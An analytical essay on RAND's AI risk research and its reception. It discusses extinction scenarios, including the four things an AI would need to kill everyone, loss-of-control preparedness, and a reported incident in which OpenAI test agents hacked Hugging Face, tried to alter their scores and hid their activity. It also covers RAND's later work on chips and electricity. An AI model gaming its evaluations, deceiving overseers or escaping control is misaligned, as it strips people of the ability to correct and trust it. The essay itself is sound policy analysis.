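Military and intelligence analysts judge a threat actor by what it can do and what it wants to do. They sometimes write this as threat = capability × intent, so there is no threat if either is zero. France's nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but American planners don't treat France as a threat because they see no intent. RAND's operational capacities mainly grade capability, and reflect intent through how much a state wants a particular target.

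Uplift is a concept from research on biological and other unconventional weapons, where the baseline is the best help an attacker could already get. RAND's 2024 experiment measured uplift as a difference between teams' scores, and the Active Site laboratory trial measured it as a ratio.

Both ideas suit government readers. An official who reads that a crime syndicate might steal a model knows which agencies pursue criminals and can ask what would stop the syndicate. A baseline keeps agencies from spending money on a danger that would be just as large without AI. Officials can use both ideas without deciding whether an AI system can have goals of its own, the question on which they and AI safety researchers are most likely to disagree.

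Measuring threats by capability, intent and uplift doesn't suit every danger. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in the journal Science that RAND lists on its website, names large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control. Only the malicious uses have an obvious threat actor. Researchers can test the capability of an AI that resists being switched off, but it may have no intent to hurt anyone and still do great harm while pursuing something else. Multiplying capability by intent then gives zero even though the danger is large. Uplift doesn't apply, since nobody is receiving help and there is no baseline.

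Geist, Meyer and colleagues took another approach in *The Ecology of AI Risk* (June 2026), deriving three indicators of AI risk from the models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. Ecologists can predict that an invasive species will crowd out native ones without knowing what it wants, and similar predictions might be possible for AI systems that spread through an economy.

### Five experts in March 2024

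RAND's own staff had worries that didn't involve an attacker. In March 2024, five experts at a RAND event discussed whether AI's risks might be catastrophic or even existential, according to the RAND newsletter *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the ethics of technology, worried about small harms that get worse over time. He compared AI to climate change and feared that it would weaken "the institutions and agency we need to live meaningful lives." RAND reported that Jonathan Welburn was most concerned that AI would increase inequality. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* described the panel as divided over which threat was most significant.

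Boudreaux's concern is close to what some AI safety researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. This process has no intent to assess and no particular day when an emergency begins. RAND (2024) lists Boudreaux among those who worked on the themes common to all the hazards in the assessment for Congress. That assessment did count a loss of human control over institutions as a possible catastrophe, but nearly all of RAND's later studies of AI without an attacker dealt with sudden events.

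### The extinction report

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, was skeptical that AI could wipe out humanity and proposed a study to find out. His two co-authors had worked on the assessment for Congress, Emily Lathrop on AI and Alvin Moon on nuclear war. The assessment's AI chapter had described accounts of an AI takeover as "thought exercises". In May 2025, about six months after the assessment, the three published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which they worked through such accounts in detail.

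Vermeer (2025) explained the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would refute it. The team preferred this to estimating a probability because it doubted that policymakers could do much with forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. It defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilization didn't count. The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, which security analysts are better at studying than whether it would try.

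They first considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might take control of the weapons through computer networks. But the team expected some people to survive even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. People are too numerous and spread out for the warheads to hit them all. The fires would make less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all of the world's usable farmland.

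Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get the number down to about 4,000, an attacker would have to leave only one person in two million alive. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be nearly 100 percent lethal and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. However, some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after most of the people who run power stations and data centers had died. The authors couldn't decide whether extinction was likely in this scenario but wouldn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). (Despite that title, the authors analyzed the scenarios on paper and nobody played a game.)

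The last scenario was malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale damage to the climate. The team didn't think that speeding up ordinary climate change would kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But factories can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces each year, could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, and no other scenario came as close to refuting it. It is weak evidence about AI, though, because the team found it unclear what AI would contribute, and people with enough chemical plants could do it themselves.

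*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also considers combinations of threats. A pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 percent lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the places where survivors lived, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

From the scenarios they worked out four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

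- the objective of causing it;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail. The four probably aren't independent, because a system clever enough to deceive governments would probably also be good at running factories and robots. If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. If they always came together, it would be 50 percent. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

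The first item on the list is intent and the other three are capabilities, so the team in effect assessed AI as a threat actor. It concluded that extinction was not plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome." This finding is useful for assessing accidents, since manufacturing hundreds of megatons of a rare gas would have to be deliberate.

It is much less useful against the argument that AI safety researchers usually make, in which extinction is a side effect or an intermediate step. An AI gathering resources for some other goal, as Allan Dafoe warned in 2018, might find people in its way. Humans have driven many species extinct without aiming to, mostly by taking their land. RAND could reply that an AI which decides to remove people for some other purpose has adopted extinction as an objective. That is fair, but then the first requirement is much easier to meet than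 it looks, because the AI no longer has to be "superevil," as Vermeer calls it.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* made a different argument against the conclusion. It argued that once people had permanently lost control, an AI could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and could take as long as it liked. This reply is especially strong on the fourth requirement. An AI that killed everyone today would lose its power supply, but one that already governed people could first have them build robots to replace its maintainers. However, the reply assumes that a lasting loss of control has already happened, and RAND's requirements about deception and physical systems are partly about how hard that would be. RAND and its critics disagree more about whether an AI could come to power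 than about how it could kill people.

Vermeer recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would help against any actor, human or not. He opposed shutting down AI development, arguing that this makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. That argument doesn't follow from the study, which didn't weigh the benefits. It also isn't quite right, because someone can care a great deal about the benefits and still accept a ten-year delay in exchange for a lower risk.

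### Preparing for a loss of control

RAND Europe treated loss of control as an emergency-planning problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 30 July 2025) defined it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition includes no attacker and no objective to cause harm.

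The authors considered such incidents increasingly plausible because researchers had seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. They found gaps at each stage of a response:

- Detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and anyone can modify an open-source model without oversight.
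- AI companies' safety policies don't agree on when to escalate a problem, and no clear threshold exists for when an incident should set off an emergency response.
- Ordinary security measures such as firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may not be enough, particularly if an AI has gained control of a lot of resources before anyone notices.

They advised governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting an incident. They also advised governments to consider mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection, and to improve the tracking of compute, which Luke Muehlhauser had proposed in 2023 for enforcing licenses. They advised developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols.

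Governments are as familiar with hazards as they are with threat actors. Emergency managers plan for hurricanes and reactor accidents, which involve no attacker, and RAND had called its six subjects "hazards" in the assessment for Congress. RAND therefore didn't need an attacker to make loss of control understandable to officials. But emergency managers do need a trigger, and nobody had agreed on one for AI. Laws and codes in California and the EU now refer to loss of control, but policymakers had to act without a shared, usable understanding of what it means, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

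*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The options are a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose them because a single country could in principle use them quickly. None was reliable, and each risked enormous damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if it starts late. These findings support that warning and make early detection the most valuable part of their advice.

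In May 2026, Gruetzemacher wrote that very little research addressed what to do after an AI begins operating outside human control. By then, RAND Europe had moved on to rehearsals with officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, using RAND's Day After method. The report was published on 1 July 2026, less than two weeks before a real incident.

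### After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes a test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could attack vulnerable software. Hundreds of its agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the test graded them. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible, and that some agents also tried to interfere with their scores or hide what they were doing.

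The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times article *'Significant loss of control'*. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the break-in before it knew who was responsible, and that OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

A year earlier, the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had faced a larger version of this when they had to respond to a cyberattack without knowing that AI agents were behind it. Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario so that the agents had no known motives even after the players learned they were responsible. At Hugging Face, the motive was fairly clear but trivial, a better test result, and no one had intended to harm the company.

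RAND's most direct response came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, in an interview with Sella Nevo. He said that a frontier model had autonomously hacked an outside company that week "to achieve its goals", and that criminals might eventually have the same abilities and more. He called cyberattacks the most imminent risk, though not necessarily the worst.

Nevo had a good reason to make this connection, since a model that can break into a company by accident can also do it at a criminal's direction. But he used the incident only as evidence of what a human attacker could soon do, although it also showed that a developer had failed to control its own models. He didn't discuss why the agents broke the rules or what OpenAI should have done to prevent it. He had limited time in the interview, which he gave before the full investigations appeared.

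Other policy organizations put the failure of control first. CNAS (2026) wrote within a week that AI capabilities were outrunning the ability to control them. In August, Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticized the companies' cybersecurity and the government's oversight of AI. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* called the incident a warning shot about alignment and control, and mentioned media reports that someone had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treated it as an accident.

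RAND doesn't appear to have published a full study of the incident by early October, possibly only because peer review takes time. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper that argues for making resilience central to national AI strategy, covers autonomous agents. But it is dated July 2026, with no day given, and Jackson may have finished it before the attack. In its August list of controls for protecting model weights, RAND still described the attackers as crime syndicates and insiders.

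RAND's wording changed more in 2025 than it did after the incident. Its researchers had already written about loss of control, rogue AI and agents without known motives when most officials still considered these hypothetical. They had suitable terms by July 2026, but the head of RAND's main AI security center still explained the incident mostly in terms of cybercrime.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). The FRONTIER Act, a second bipartisan bill introduced that day, included incident reporting. Somani and colleagues had recommended similar measures in a RAND report a year earlier, but there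 is no sign that the report led to either bill. The first bill's sponsors cited the incident, and a draft of the second had been circulating since June. Timothy Laseter, a business professor, warned that companies might hide incidents if reporting one led automatically to punishment, which is a problem for any version of RAND's proposal for mandatory reporting.

### The case for translation and the case against

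RAND's defenders can say that translation turned fears into claims that someone could check. The 2024 red-team study could have found large uplift but found none that it could measure, and most arguments about AI catastrophe can't be tested this way. Companies adopted the security levels because a security team can act on them. Mitre's criticism of worried technologists also has some truth, since an agency can't do anything specific about a warning that an AI might take over.

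Translation protects against both people and machines. Hugging Face stopped the break-in with defenses that would have worked against a human hacker. Likewise, reaching SL4 would make it harder for a company's own AI to escape, whether or not anyone there believed in that danger.

Critics can answer that good defenses don't explain why an attack happened. If a model breaks into a company because its training rewarded high scores by any means, the remedy is probably to change the training, and a threat assessment would never identify that. OpenAI's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. RAND's best-known AI work, its security levels and uplift tests, doesn't address this kind of misalignment. Companies and officials could use that work more easily than the rest of RAND's research, so what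 reached them was narrower than what RAND's researchers had studied.

RAND was still publishing on misalignment in 2025, but its methods differed from those of its uplift studies, which had teams, scores and comparison groups. The misalignment publications reviewed what was known, worked through scenarios on paper or recorded what officials did in an exercise. None of them measured how a model behaves.

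The difficulty of measuring loss of control no longer explains this difference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's loss-of-control scale. Investigators could read what the agents at OpenAI had written to each other. The institute's earlier *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) had applied the intelligence term "indications and warning" to the same subject. An agency can now get graded levels and early warnings for a danger with no human attacker, and RAND has the staff and the partnership with METR to produce them.

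The critics are most clearly right about the gradual loss of human influence that Boudreaux described in 2024. This loss has no attacker, and it would never trigger an emergency plan because no incident would occur. RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* treats people's meaningful control over their lives as a condition for benefiting from AI, but agencies would find that principle harder to use than a score. RAND could measure the loss by tracking, over several years, which decisions agencies and companies leave to AI and how often a person overrules it.

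## RAND's AI work after the 2025 change of administration

In January 2025, many of the officials RAND had been advising left office. Senator Ted Cruz, who had accused RAND of helping its donors shape Biden's executive order on AI, became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House. RAND continued to study theft, biological misuse and loss of control, but it also did much more work on electricity for data centers and competition with China. It may have done this to suit the new administration, or it may already have been moving in that direction.

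### What the new administration changed

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told senior officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House science office, OSTP (2025), asked the public to submit suggestions for the plan by 15 March. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, published 10,068 responses.

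While officials were writing the plan, the Commerce Department undid two more of Biden's policies. In May it announced the repeal of the AI diffusion rule, days before companies had to start complying with it. The rule, issued in the last week of Biden's term, sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. It also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

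In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In 2026 NIST, the center's parent agency, also removed "safety" from the name of the center's consortium of outside organizations and revised the consortium's research scope.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which Trump presented on 23 July 2025, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But it also called for several measures that AI safety researchers had wanted, including tighter enforcement of chip export controls, screening of people who order synthetic DNA, and government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. It also called for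 technical standards for high-security data centers. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the plan's support for research at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on understanding and controlling AI models.

The administration objected much more to rules for AI companies than to security work. RAND's five security levels fit this policy well because RAND had always offered them as voluntary guidance, but Jeff Alstott's 2023 proposal that the government should be able to block an unsafe model did not fit it.

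### Chips and compute

Lennart Heim, who had called in 2022 for better protection of AI companies against states, was a leading researcher on compute at RAND by 2025. A few days before Trump took office, he published a RAND paper on the diffusion rule, about whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. The rule encouraged countries to accept American security conditions by letting those that did get more chips. RAND's compute research was therefore already about American influence abroad while Biden was president.

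In May 2025 Heim argued that Chinese models were catching up with American ones but that the United States still had a large advantage in total computing power. A country with few chips can produce a model close to the best by putting most of them into one training run, but it then has fewer left to run that model for customers, test new ideas or operate many AI agents. On this view, export controls can be working even when Chinese models score nearly as well as American ones.

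This argument is plausible, but it makes the controls harder to judge, because a large gap between the two countries' models counts as evidence that the controls work, while a small gap doesn't count as evidence that they fail. The best test is probably how many advanced chips China has and how widely its companies can offer their models, but both are much harder for outsiders to measure than benchmark scores.

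The administration's plan called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, but in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. RAND continued to recommend export controls. Its *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The researchers advised the United States to coordinate export controls with its allies and to give the government more visibility into frontier AI development.

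The reporting rule that Trump had revoked was also meant to give the government visibility. The researchers didn't say how the government should get it, so an official could accept their advice without bringing back the rule.

### Electricity for data centers

RAND's largest new subject was electricity. In late January 2025 Heim and two colleagues estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 gigawatts by 2027, enough to nearly double what all data centers had needed in 2022, and 327 gigawatts by 2030. Both estimates assume that the recent exponential growth in AI computing continues. The researchers warned that if the United States couldn't supply the power, companies might build abroad, where their technology would be easier to steal.

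RAND published this report eight days after Trump's inauguration, so it must have done nearly all the work under Biden. In his last week in office, Biden had ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers.

RAND then studied what was holding back the American power supply. In *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, an economist whom RAND lists as CAST's AI energy lead, and his colleagues identified 66 barriers from published research and discussions with experts. They kept the 17 that policymakers could probably address by 2030 with meaningful federal help, sorted these into four groups, and estimated how much capacity addressing each could add.

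| Problem | Example of a remedy | Extra capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow permits | Plan energy sites on federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Slow, costly grid connections | Let new plants use spare connection rights at existing sites | 65–130 GW |
| Underused transmission lines | Reward operators for technology that gets more out of existing lines | 0–7 GW or more |
| Little use of backup and on-site power | Encourage data centers to switch to their own generators in emergencies | 11–106 GW |

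The study's estimate of 92 to 297 gigawatts is the sum of these ranges. Adding them assumes each group of reforms delivers its full benefit regardless of the others, yet the researchers also say faster permits will help little if projects are still waiting for a grid connection. Reaching the upper total would require the best result in all four groups at once, while the lower total requires only modest results in each. RAND says these are uncertain ranges, not precise forecasts.

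Backup and on-site power account for nearly half of the gap between the two totals. They mostly free capacity when the grid is under strain, because a data center that runs on its own generators for a few hours leaves more grid power for everyone else. The amount freed depends on how many data center owners agree to take part.

Even without reforms, the United States plans to add about 300 gigawatts of power capacity. RAND estimates that this would yield only about 82 gigawatts of dependable capacity by 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* The lower figure allows for projects that never get built, plants that close and sources that can't always run. RAND also assumed that data centers can't cut their use when the grid is short of power. If some can, the country would need less new capacity.

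RAND's *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* suggested that the Rockport power plant in Indiana could provide 4.2 gigawatts of dependable capacity by 2030. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared sites where companies could build data centers. The top three were two Texas sites, Pantex and Stargate, and Missouri's Kansas City National Security Campus. Pantex assembles nuclear weapons, and the Kansas City campus makes parts for them. Three months later, *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) examined shortages of the electrical equipment that data centers need.

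AI safety researchers had not asked for most of this work. Luke Muehlhauser worried that subsidies for chipmaking would bring powerful AI sooner, and the same concern applies to cheap and plentiful electricity. RAND could reply that if companies are going to build these data centers anyway, the world is safer with them in the United States, where security agencies can help guard them. That argument holds only if companies would otherwise build them elsewhere at about the same speed. If a shortage of American power would delay them for years, someone who wanted more time for safety research would oppose much of RAND's advice on energy.

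### Titles, readers and recommendations

RAND's best-known AI reports under Biden had titles about dangers, such as the theft of model weights and biological attacks. Several later titles are about gaining an advantage, including the grid report on winning the AI race and a September 2026 paper, "A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence". "Winning the AI Race" was also the name of the event where Trump presented his plan.

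But a selection of titles can support either explanation. In 2025 RAND also published reports with "extinction risk", "biological weapons risk" and "loss of control" in their titles. In RAND's July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Joel Predd and Matan Chorev combined the two themes, calling for U.S. government steps that would "mitigate risks and turbocharge U.S. competitiveness."

The recommendations changed less than the titles.

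| Subject | Advice under Biden | Advice under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Companies should adopt measures from five security levels | Companies can adopt 262 controls from a federal catalog |
| Frontier models | Independent assessors should examine them, and the government should be able to block them | The government should have more visibility into their development |
| Compute | Owners of large clusters should report them and check their customers | The United States should coordinate export controls with allies and supply more power |
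| Biological misuse | DNA sellers should screen customers and orders | Developers should protect biological tools and data, and governments should prepare health services |
| Loss of control | Governments should fund safety research and keep people in charge of dangerous decisions | Governments should agree on warning signs and consider mandatory reporting |

The biggest difference is over frontier models, but the earlier advice was Alstott's own. RAND's 2024 report on model weights had also already left government rules out of scope. On loss of control, RAND Europe asked for more in 2025 than the assessment for Congress had recommended in 2024.

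RAND still wrote mainly for American policymakers, but it advised them on more subjects. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) used 26 games to study what might happen if advanced AI badly disrupted the economy, and was intended to inform researchers and the public as well as policymakers. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article that RAND reposted that December, recommended that Washington build a "conversion machine" to turn AI discoveries into military and economic strength before rivals could copy them.

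### Money, staff and leadership

RAND's income from contracts and grants hardly changed in the first year of the new administration. It was $426.2 million in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, and $426.5 million the year before, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Income from work that clients bought fell by about 5 percent, while grants rose by about 19 percent. Federal agencies provided 92 percent of RAND's American contract and grant income, up from 89 percent. In April 2026 RAND expected no significant contract terminations.

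Contributions grew much faster, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million, and about three-quarters of the new money came with conditions on when or how RAND could spend it. RAND's list of funders gives a lower total for contributions, $59.2 million, probably because the accounts count a pledge in full when the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years. At the end of the year, one unnamed donor accounted for about $35 million, or 68 percent, of the pledged money RAND had yet to receive. The accounts don't show how much of the money was for AI, and Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million gift in May 2025 explains very little of the increase.

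Casuso (2025), in *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*, reported that RAND laid off 192 employees, 73 of them in Santa Monica. The layoffs affected more than 11 percent of staff, according to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*. RAND's spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, called the decision "difficult but necessary" and said it returned staffing to the level of a few years earlier. The Santa Monica layoffs included policy analysts, behavioral scientists and engineers, but the job titles don't show which research programs lost staff.

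RAND probably needed to save money because, according to its accounts, its spending rose by 17 percent in fiscal year 2025 while its client income stayed flat. Donors had restricted most of the new gifts, so RAND couldn't use them to fill the gap. If those restrictions favored AI, the AI program could have grown while other parts of RAND shrank, but the accounts don't show whether this happened.

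Most of the people in charge of the AI program stayed. In July 2026 RAND's *Leadership* page still listed Matheny as president and Chorev, who had worked in Biden's State Department, as head of the Global and Emerging Risks division. Jim Mitre, who had presented the five problems of AGI to the Senate, was now RAND's chief research officer. Anu Narayanan, a co-author of the catastrophic risk assessment for Congress, ran the division that does much of RAND's work for the Pentagon. RAND hadn't replaced former Biden officials with Trump supporters. Its trustees include Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and former members of Obama's cabinet.

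Relations with the Pentagon seem to have stayed good. Jamison (2026), in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*, reported a $452.5 million order for RAND's main defense research center, under a contract worth up to $985.6 million. Such orders usually run for several years, so the sum isn't comparable with annual income. By autumn 2026, RAND's *National Security Research Division* was calling its main client the "Department of War", the name Trump had given the Defense Department.

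RAND has fewer visible financial ties to the agencies that set AI policy for civilians. *How We Are Funded* lists the Pentagon's AI office and the State Department's envoy for emerging technology among RAND's clients for fiscal year 2025. The only Commerce Department client listed is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation apparently bought no more than $100,000 of research from RAND that year. RAND did present its SL3 controls at NIST's July 2026 workshop, and it advertised for someone at CAST to lead its engagement with the White House and regulators. CAST didn't exist before October 2025, so the job involved dealing with Trump's officials.

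### Adaptation or continuity

If RAND had changed its AI work to please the new administration, the changes would likely have begun after the 2024 election and been concentrated in work that agencies paid for. RAND would also likely have said little about subjects the administration disliked.

RAND's interest in competition with China began well before the 2025 change of administration. Matheny used part of an October 2023 gift for a new center on China, and Mitre and Predd launched their work on the geopolitics of AGI that December. Security was central to RAND's work on model weights from the start. It is less clear whether the change of administration influenced RAND's energy research, which began under Biden but was mostly published under Trump.

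The new administration did not pay for RAND's most competitive-sounding work either. The September 2026 strategy for superintelligence was independently initiated, and *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) names among its donors Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and Longview, which had already funded RAND's work on AI risk. Matt Chessen, who presents the strategy, describes seven others, including a moratorium and acceleration, and argues that choosing one too early or too late would leave the United States with fewer options. He wants the country to secure both a geopolitical advantage and humanity's survival. The donors may have thought that advice in these terms was more likely to be heard under Trump. If so, some of the adaptation to the new administration came from them rather than from RAND.

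RAND also continued to publish on subjects unwelcome to the administration. Twelve days after the Action Plan, *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argued that efforts by both countries to reduce the risks were "not only ... possible but essential." RAND researchers kept publishing on loss of control, and their advice on mandatory reporting conflicted with Trump's decision to end Biden's reporting rule.

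RAND therefore seems to have mostly kept its choice of subjects but adapted its language to the new administration. It could have published a paper on building power plants without putting "to Win the AI Race" in the title, and it presumably chose those words because its readers were using them. The administration also moved some way toward RAND's position, if Goldman was right that it was coming to accept many of Biden's policies.

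RAND's energy work is the hardest to attribute to either explanation, because AI companies' plans for enormous data centers would have made electricity an important subject under any president. But RAND's advice on energy is also the furthest from what safety researchers first wanted. The security levels RAND proposed in 2024 would make models harder to steal without making AI more powerful, whereas a hundred extra gigawatts would let companies train and run much more capable models, whether or not anyone had learned to control them.
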